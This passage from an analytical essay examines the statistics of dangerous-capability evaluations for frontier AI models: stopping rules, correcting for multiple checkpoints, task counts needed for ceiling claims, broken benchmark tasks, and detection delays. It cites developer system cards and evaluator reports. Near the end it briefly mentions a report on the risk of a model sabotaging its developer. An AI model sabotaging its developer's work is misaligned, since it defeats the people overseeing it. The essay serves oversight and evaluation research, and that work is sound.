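The intervals are wider because they allow for checks of the results that evaluators may never make. This general-purpose version needs 29 straight failures to exclude a 20% success rate, while a bet designed to test 2% against 20% needs 15. If the decision depends on one threshold, evaluators save many attempts by designing the bet around it.

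### Savings on large question sets, and on five tasks

Three 2026 papers apply these ideas to language models. The savings look attractive, but most of the data come from large sets of questions that are cheap to run.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences for a model's average score on a fixed set of questions. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions the new model will answer correctly, and use those predictions to choose the next question. In tests on synthetic sets of 500 questions, no selection method was always best, and random selection was often competitive. They don't report a single figure for the percentage of questions saved. Progress was slower when the new model differed more from earlier ones, which is discouraging for the hardest level, because the first model to succeed there will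 solve tasks that earlier models failed.

*CELEUS* (2026) also stops once an interval is narrow enough, here five percentage points wide. A smaller model helps predict which answers are wrong, so people or programs need to check fewer of them. On three pools of 68,000 to 128,000 questions, it needed 54% to 62% fewer checked answers than a standard e-value method. It also kept its stated coverage in a simulation where an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16% of the time instead of 5%. However, it reduces only the grading, because the model being tested still answers every question in the pool. It would therefore save little on a cyber range, where almost all the expense is in the runs rather than in checking flags.

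*CELEUS* extends its interval from the pool to all similar questions by adding a margin that depends only on the size of the pool. With the paper's settings, the margin is under half a percentage point for 128,000 questions. For five tasks it would be 66 points in each direction, which would make the interval practically useless for judging the level. Reducing the margin to five points would take 877 tasks.

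*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. It fits a hierarchical Bayesian model as results arrive and stops the test when the interval for the average score is narrow enough or has almost stopped narrowing. It can also stop repeating a single question whose result is already clear. In nine trials with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each question, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts, and 59% to 84% in the three trials with pass-or-fail scoring. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average.

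Pilditch warns that smaller designs will save less. By default, the tool stops a test once the 97% interval is no more than five percentage points wide. With a uniform prior, a model would have to fail one task 68 times in a row to reach that width, so the rule would not shorten a 30-attempt test of a model that keeps failing.

When successes are rare, an early run of failures can make the estimate look more precise than it is. Optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In a test on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%, the tool without this safeguard stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. The extra 790 attempts are easy to run for short questions but impractical for simulated break-ins.

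With only five hard tasks, the methods that still work are mostly those that never needed a large pool of tasks. Wald's test and the simple bets work for repeated attempts at one task, however few tasks there are. It also makes sense to stop testing a task after consistent results and use the remaining attempts on other tasks. In the invented test, evaluators could have stopped task A early and used its remaining attempts on D, the only task with mixed results. This would make the estimate of the average over tasks A to E more precise, but would do little to improve the estimate of the level average.

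Pooling repeated attempts at the same few tasks in one sequential test can push the error rate far above the stated 5%. Suppose a model's average success rate at the level is 20%, but it solves any given task either always or never. It then fails all five tasks with probability 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. With three attempts at each task, a third of such tests would produce fifteen straight failures and a verdict of "not crossed". For a verdict on the level, each attempt must be at a new task drawn at random, so a model that fails every attempt must be tested on fifteen different tasks before the verdict can be "not crossed".

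### Whether the stopping rule matters to a Bayesian

Whether a result is statistically significant can depend on when the evaluator planned to stop. Suppose a model succeeds three times in ten attempts, with the third success on the tenth attempt, and we want to test whether its true success rate is below 60%. If the true rate were 60%, three or fewer successes in ten attempts would happen 5.5% of the time, so an evaluator who had planned ten attempts would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level. An evaluator who had planned to continue until the third success would find the same results significant, because needing ten or more attempts would happen only 2.5% of the time.

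Many Bayesians find this absurd. In both cases the results have a probability proportional to p³(1 − p)⁷, so the same prior leads to the same posterior. Under this "Stopping Rule Principle", Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever rule ended the data collection. Pilditch cites the principle as a key reason to use Bayesian methods for early stopping.

The objection concerns what "valid" means. If evaluators start from a uniform prior and check the Bayesian 95% interval after every attempt on the earlier task, where p is exactly 50%, the interval excludes 50% at some point within 30 attempts in 21% of tests. This is more often than the Clopper-Pearson interval did. A developer who stops at that point would report a confident but wrong conclusion.

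A Bayesian can reply that this calculation fixes p at an unlucky value. If the true rates of many models followed the prior, 95% of the reported intervals would contain the true rate, even with this stopping rule. That is correct, but the 95% is an average over models, and it relies on a prior that nobody can check for the first model to approach a dangerous level. The frequentist guarantee holds for each value of p separately. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) argue more generally in *Bayes with No Shame* that a guarantee under one criterion need not hold under another, and they count Bayesian optimality and validity under continuous checking as separate criteria.

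The two camps agree when p has only two possible values. If both values are equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian who stops at 95% certainty stops when the results are 19 times as likely under one value as under the other, which is exactly Wald's rule. The camps disagree when the prior covers a range of values, as it does in most practical tools.

Optstop also shows practical limits to the principle. Pilditch notes that it does not strictly apply to the tool's estimates for single questions, because their priors depend on the data. In a separate simulation with moderate differences between questions, the statistical model's nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. It therefore seems unwise to rely on the principle alone when testing for a dangerous capability. Evaluators who prefer Bayesian stopping can simulate their whole procedure with p set at the threshold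 and publish how often it gives the wrong verdict.

### Stopping at the first success

Evaluators often stop as soon as a model solves a task once. If they only want to know whether the model can do the task at all, one success is enough, provided it is real. Kaur puts the strength of a reproduced finding at 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure falsely reports a success. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the finding multiplies the odds that the model can do the task by 100. It is therefore worth using the effort saved by stopping to reproduce the success and read the record of how the model achieved it.

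The same rule is a poor test of a success rate. A model with p = 2% has a 26% chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts, so declaring "crossed" after any success would be wrong about a quarter of the time for such a model.

Stopping at the first success also distorts estimates. If that success comes on attempt N, the observed success rate is 1/N, which early luck can inflate badly. For a model with a true success rate of 5%, the observed rate averages 16%. An interval that accounts for the stopping rule is still useful. A first success on the tenth attempt gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 34%, compared with 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten planned attempts. Readers need to know both N and the stopping rule to calculate this interval.

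### Testing one checkpoint after another

Developers test several checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) and several capabilities, and each test adds a chance of error. Suppose ten checkpoints all have p = 20% on a task. If each has a 4.7% chance of wrongly passing Wald's test as "not crossed", the chance that at least one passes is 38%. A developer who makes small changes and retests until a version passes has good odds of eventually releasing a model that has crossed, even without intending to deceive anyone.

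Results from one checkpoint cannot simply count towards the next one's test, because the model has changed. A finding that the model has reached the top level probably still holds after further training, though training can also remove skills. A claim that the model is still below that level needs new evidence at each checkpoint.

With ten checkpoints, the Bonferroni correction allows each test an error rate of 0.5%. If the evaluators tighten only the chance of a false crossing, a crossing takes three successes with at most eight failures, and they can still clear the model after 15 straight failures. If they tighten only the chance of a missed crossing, clearing the model takes 26 straight failures instead of 15. A developer who repeatedly claims that each checkpoint is safe needs the second correction, even though it takes more attempts. The evaluators also have to know the number of checkpoints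 beforehand. If they don't, they can allow 2.5% for the first checkpoint and halve the rate for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

When evaluators test one model on several capabilities, Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and often clears more capabilities. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose evaluators want to show that a model's success rate is below 30% on each of five capabilities, and it fails all of its 10, 12, 14, 16 and 20 planned attempts at them. The p-values are 2.8%, 1.4%, 0.7%, 0.3% and 0.1%. Bonferroni's limit of 1% clears only the last three capabilities, while Holm's limits, which rise from 1% to 5%, clear all five. The basic Simes procedure can show that the model is below the threshold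 on at least one capability, but not on which.

Tests of different capabilities often share a scaffold or a simulated network, so their errors may be related in ways nobody has measured. E-values make this easier to handle. Khosravi and Huo rely on the fact that an average of e-values computed from the same data is also a valid e-value, however the separate ones are related. Two successes in the first two attempts at one capability turn the gambler's $1 into $100. Even if the gamblers on four other capabilities have lost everything, the average is $20, which is enough to conclude at the 5% level that the model's success rate is above 2% on at least one of the five.

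## How many hard tasks a credible ceiling needs

A ceiling claim about a whole level depends mostly on how many different tasks the model has been tested on. The bound for repeated failures at one task also applies to failures across different tasks. If evaluators draw M tasks at random from a level and the model fails them all, the share of tasks at that level it can do may still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/M), at 95% confidence. This upper bound is 45% with 5 tasks, 26% with 10, 14% with 20 and 5% with 59.

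### When the attempts miss a real ability

This bound assumes that a model always solves a task it is able to do, but a model that succeeds only occasionally may fail every attempt by chance. Suppose "able to do" means succeeding on at least 20% of attempts. The probability that the model solves such a task at least once in n attempts is then at least 1 − 0.8^n, which is 89% for ten attempts. To allow for missed abilities, evaluators should divide the bound by this probability. With five tasks and ten attempts at each, the 45% becomes about 50%.

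| Tasks, all failed | Bound if ability always shows | 10 attempts each | 3 attempts each | 1 attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 50% | 92% | no limit |
| 10 | 26% | 29% | 53% | no limit |
| 20 | 14% | 16% | 29% | 70% |
| 59 | 5% | 6% | 10% | 25% |

Ten attempts per task give nearly as tight a bound as unlimited attempts, while doubling the number of tasks cuts the bound almost in half. If evaluators can run only 60 attempts but have as many tasks as they need, spreading the attempts across more tasks is still best. Sixty tasks with one attempt each give a bound of 24%, 20 tasks with three attempts each give 29%, and six tasks with ten attempts each give 44%.

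Real tests often have fewer than five hard tasks of a given kind. In the cyber suite that Anthropic used for its model Claude Opus 4.5, a "hard" challenge is one that would take a person much more than four hours. The suite had nine hard challenges in cryptography, two in attacking websites, two in exploiting flaws in running software and one in reverse engineering. A model that failed all nine cryptography challenges might still be able to do up to 28% of such challenges. The limit rises to 78% for a model that failed both challenges in a category of two, and to 95% for one that failed the only challenge in its category. Anthropic allows 30 attempts per challenge, so the chance that a model fails a challenge it can do adds little to these figures. Anthropic treats attacks on whole networks as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, but none of the four challenges in that category was rated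 hard.

### Rules that allow some successes

Requiring a model to fail every task is a strict standard for a long test. A model that can do only 10% of the tasks at a level has an 88% chance of solving at least one of 20. Evaluators can allow for this by deciding beforehand how many successes they will tolerate, but then they need more tasks. The table gives the smallest number of tasks that supports each claim at the 5% level.

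| Claim about the share of tasks the model can do | No successes allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Below 30% | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| Below 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

These tests place the burden of proof on the ceiling claim, whereas a majority rule treats declaring a false crossing and missing a real one as equally bad. If the threshold is half the tasks at the level, evaluators might declare a crossing when the model solves at least 3 of 5 tasks, or at least 13 of 25. The next table gives the chance of declaring a crossing under four such rules, for different true shares of tasks the model can solve.

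| Rule | True share 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 16% | 32% | 68% | 84% |
| At least 8 of 15 | 5% | 21% | 79% | 95% |
| At least 13 of 25 | 2% | 15% | 85% | 98% |
| At least 33 of 65 | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |

With five tasks, a model well below the threshold still appears to cross it about one time in six. With 25 tasks, that error almost disappears, but a model that can do 40% or 60% of the tasks is still misjudged 15% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 65 tasks. About 15 to 25 tasks therefore seems a sensible minimum for a level where models are likely to be far above or below the threshold.

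All these numbers are for unrelated tasks. If tasks come in families of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same family, about 45 tasks provide as much evidence as 25 unrelated ones.

### The error rates of a published rule

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains a numerical pass rule. It applies to the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software-repair tasks mentioned earlier. The subset has 45 tasks that people estimated would take more than an hour. A model passes if it solves more than 50% of them on average over ten runs, which means more than 22.5 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 20.4, or 45.3%. (The wording of the rule still refers to 42 problems, the number Anthropic used for earlier models. On those, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 18.4, or 43.8%.)

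The rule's error rates depend on how much of the variation lies between tasks. If that share is two thirds, as in METR's pattern for GPT-5, the standard error for these 45 tasks alone is about 1.4 percentage points. Sonnet 4.5 is more than three standard errors below the line, so its result on this set is reliable. Even a model whose true average on the set was 48% would wrongly pass only about 7% of the time.

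The standard error for the average over all tasks of this kind is about 6.2 points, so the 95% interval for Sonnet 4.5 is 33% to 58%, which includes the threshold. The table compares the rule with the same rule applied to only five tasks, using a normal approximation that is rough for five.

| True level average | Chance of a wrong verdict, 45 tasks | Chance of a wrong verdict, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
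| 40% or 60% | 5% | 29% |
| 45% or 55% | 21% | 39% |

Anthropic's rule is a good test by the standards of this field, but it can't settle a case as close as Sonnet 4.5's. The score also differs from what the rule is meant to measure, which is whether a model can "reliably" complete most tasks that would take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. A model that solved every task half the time would average 50% without being reliable at any of them.

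### What one broken task does to a level of five

Some tasks in a test can't be solved as written, or can be passed with incomplete work. Two audits in 2026 found many more of these than most users probably expected. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, is research-level. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, 19 (38%) had errors. Epoch corrected 12 of these and removed seven, leaving 43 problems in the tier.

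The other audit covered SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 longer programming tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some tests rejected correct programs because they checked details that weren't in the instructions. Other tasks had misleading instructions or left out requirements. Others had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass, and this was the issue human reviewers picked most often for 9.4% of the tasks in the benchmark.

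Five tasks drawn at random from the original Tier 4 would have had a 92% chance of including at least one with an error. At a defect rate of 30%, the chance would be 83%. If one of the five tasks is impossible, a requirement of "at least 3 of 5" becomes "at least 3 of 4", and the chance of missing a crossing by a model that can do 70% of sound tasks rises from 16% to 35%. If the faulty task instead accepts almost any answer, the chance of a false crossing by a model that can do only 30% of sound tasks also rises from 16% to 35%. For a model that fails all five, one impossible task raises the upper bound on the share of sound tasks it can do from 45% to 53%, because only four failures count.

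A single broken task matters less in a larger test. If one of 25 tasks is impossible, the chance of failing to detect that a model has crossed the threshold, when it solves 70% of the solvable tasks, rises only from about 2% to 3%. If five are impossible, it rises to 23%. Adding tasks therefore doesn't help much if the same fraction of the new ones are broken.

As models improve, their remaining failures become less informative. If a quarter of tasks are broken and reject correct work, a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks will have about 77% of its failures on broken ones. Evaluators should therefore audit any unsolved task at the hardest level before counting it as evidence for a ceiling.

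Careful selection doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that expert engineers reviewed 1,699 problems to create that set. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described the 500 they kept as verified to be non-problematic, but OpenAI later concluded that the set had fundamental design problems and that models had seen some of its contents. The SWE-bench Pro tasks all had reference solutions too, but a reference solution proves only that one answer passes, and other correct answers may still fail.

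A level with few tasks at least takes little work to audit. OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspicious tasks, or 1,430 reviews in total. Reviewing five hard tasks the same way would take 25 reviews.

### Why hard tasks are scarce

The computing cost is substantial but not prohibitive. Ten attempts at each of 59 tasks, with 100 million tokens per attempt, would use 59 billion tokens and cost about $136,000 at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. People's time is harder to obtain. To measure how long a task takes, METR hires skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience and averages the times of those who succeed. If each task takes 20 hours and half the attempts fail, getting three successful timings takes about 120 hours. For 25 tasks, that is 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one person's working time. For 59 tasks, it is about three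 and a half years. Experts would also need time to write and check the tasks.

These costs explain why even well-funded testers have few long tasks. AISI's main collection of short, self-contained cyber tests has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI has only a few human timings for them. The later Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint solved all six every time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with the same budget, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Solving all six shows, at 95% confidence, that a model can do at least 61% of similar tasks. This passes a threshold of half, but the collection has no harder tasks to show where the next ceiling might be.

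Critics of METR's time-horizon test argued in April 2026 that METR could easily fix it by paying for more long tasks, especially ones that take people between 16 hours and five days. Researchers at METR said they were working on it, but denied that money was the only obstacle. Collecting even the incomplete human timings for the existing suite had taken several researcher-years. One researcher expected the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length. He or she also expected longer tasks to be less valuable, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. METR had also helped to build a new set of long programming tasks with Epoch AI, but it was less representative than the old suite, and models had partly mastered it before it was finished.

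Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different uses of a test. Estimating a time horizon requires a human completion time for every task, either measured or estimated by experts. A claim about the ceiling doesn't require these times, provided the tasks resemble the activity evaluators are worried about and somebody has shown that each one can be solved. Evaluators who only need to know whether a model has reached the ceiling could therefore skip most of the timings and spend the money on more tasks. Models could still master a test before it is finished, which is a good reason to start with tasks well beyond what current models can do.

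### How thin testing delays the discovery of a crossing

Models keep improving while evaluators build their tests, so a shortage of hard tasks also affects when they notice a crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, provide a simple mathematical model of this delay. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assign each part of the scale a test sensitivity, the rate at which tests there reveal that an AI system has reached it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed. The probability that they have still missed a crossing is

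e^(−S), where S is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's current level.

In the main example, the threshold is 5. With a sensitivity of 0.5 per unit up to 10, S is 2.5 and evaluators miss the crossing 8% of the time. When they do notice it, the average delay is about 1.5 units of progress. If testing is sparse above 6 and the sensitivity there falls to 0.1, S is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to 41%. The average delay falls to 1.27 units, but only because it excludes the many missed crossings.

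Much stronger testing just above the threshold makes up for most of this. With a sensitivity of 2 between levels 5 and 6, and the same thin testing above that, evaluators miss the crossing 9% of the time and the average delay is just under 0.5 units. But if the threshold is in the thinly tested region, they miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, however good their tests at lower levels are.

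If each task has a 10% chance of revealing that a system has reached its level, a sensitivity of 2 corresponds to about 19 independent tasks per unit of progress, a sensitivity of 0.5 to about five, and a sensitivity of 0.1 to about one. If one unit of progress takes four months, a delay of 1.27 units is about five months.

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and they say that real test sensitivities are hard to infer. They also assume that tests never give false alarms and that danger varies along only one dimension. Still, the model supports their advice to split the testing budget between the capabilities that current models almost have and those at the threshold. Evaluators who concentrate on the first can fall behind if progress speeds up, while those who test only at the threshold get little warning that a model is approaching it. Bova and colleagues also recommend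 starting early, because a late start means building more tests in less time.

### Declaring the result inconclusive

When evaluators can't get enough tasks, the most accurate conclusion is often that the test was inconclusive. Anthropic's rule for a virology test allows for this result. A score below 50% rules out the capability that would require its third level of safeguards (ASL-3), and a score above 80% counts as evidence that the model has it. Scores in between lead to further evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza version, just inside the middle range.

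On a level of five tasks, evaluators could conclude that the model has reached the level if it solves four or five, that it has not if it solves none or one, and call two or three inconclusive. If the model's true success rate is either 30% or 70%, the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 16% with a single cutoff at three successes to 3%, but 44% of tests end without a verdict. This trade-off is worthwhile if more testing can follow. If a launch date is close, an inconclusive result can easily become permission to proceed, so evaluators need to state beforehand what will happen after one.

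### Treating the level as crossed

One possible default is to apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5. It hadn't determined that the model needed ASL-3 protection but couldn't clearly rule out the risks, so it applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". This default makes sense when missing a threshold crossing would do much more harm than wrongly declaring one. It also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, since they can lift the restrictions only with better evidence.

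Precaution based on weak tests will often restrict models that don't need it. If evaluators decide that a model has reached the level when it solves any of five tasks, they will miss only 3% of models that can do half the tasks at that level, but they will also restrict 41% of those that can do just a tenth. Precaution also requires safeguards that already exist. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected to need much stronger safeguards for its highest threshold in automated AI research but hadn't worked them out in detail.

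### Setting the alarm at a lower level

Evaluators can instead set an alarm at an easier level that has more tasks. In the invented test, they might treat a model as possibly able to do level four once it solves at least 10 of the 20 level-three tasks. A model that can do 70% of level-three tasks would trigger this alarm 98% of the time, making the alarm much more reliable than any rule based on five tasks. The alarm would also leave some time to prepare before the model reaches level four.

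But the alarm protects against level four only if models reach level three first, and a model with unusual strengths might not. Alarms are also designed to go off too early, and they stop being useful once they do. Anthropic set a conservative threshold of 0.6 on a suite of AI research tasks. Scores below it would rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514, but Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0.604, so the suite could no longer rule out the ability. A score above the threshold doesn't show that a model has the ability, so the developer needs another way to decide.

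### Turning to other kinds of evidence

Anthropic had 18 of its staff each spend more than two hours testing Opus 4.5 on their work, and none thought it had crossed the threshold. Opus 4.6 had mastered most of the automated tests, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

There is a reasonable case for asking people who use the model, because they see it deal with vague instructions, large projects and changing priorities, which are hard to build into an automatically scored task. Anthropic also argued that a representative set of research tasks might cost more and work less well than measuring the model's effects inside the company.

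A survey of 16 people has the same problem as a test of 16 tasks, though. Anthropic reported in its summary that none of the 16 believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if they were a random sample, up to 17% of similar staff could disagree. In the detailed results, 11 thought such a replacement unlikely, three likely and two already possible, so the zero isn't a simple count of those answers. Respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. They also worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

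The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought that the system for making such decisions had broken down, and that other companies' systems were worse. Anthropic described the model as being in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as a precaution. That seems more defensible than relying on the staff survey alone, because the report didn't depend on the staff being right.

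Another option is to replace many artificial tasks with one very realistic experiment. One proposal in biology is to give people without training $50,000 each and a secure laboratory, and ask them to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have help from an AI model and half would have only the internet. Success would be much more persuasive than a high score on written questions, and comparing the groups would show how much the model contributed. But the trial would be slow and expensive, and it would raise ethical problems. It would also need enough participants to avoid the small-sample errors that affect a test with five hard tasks. By the time it ended, a more capable model might have replaced the one it tested.
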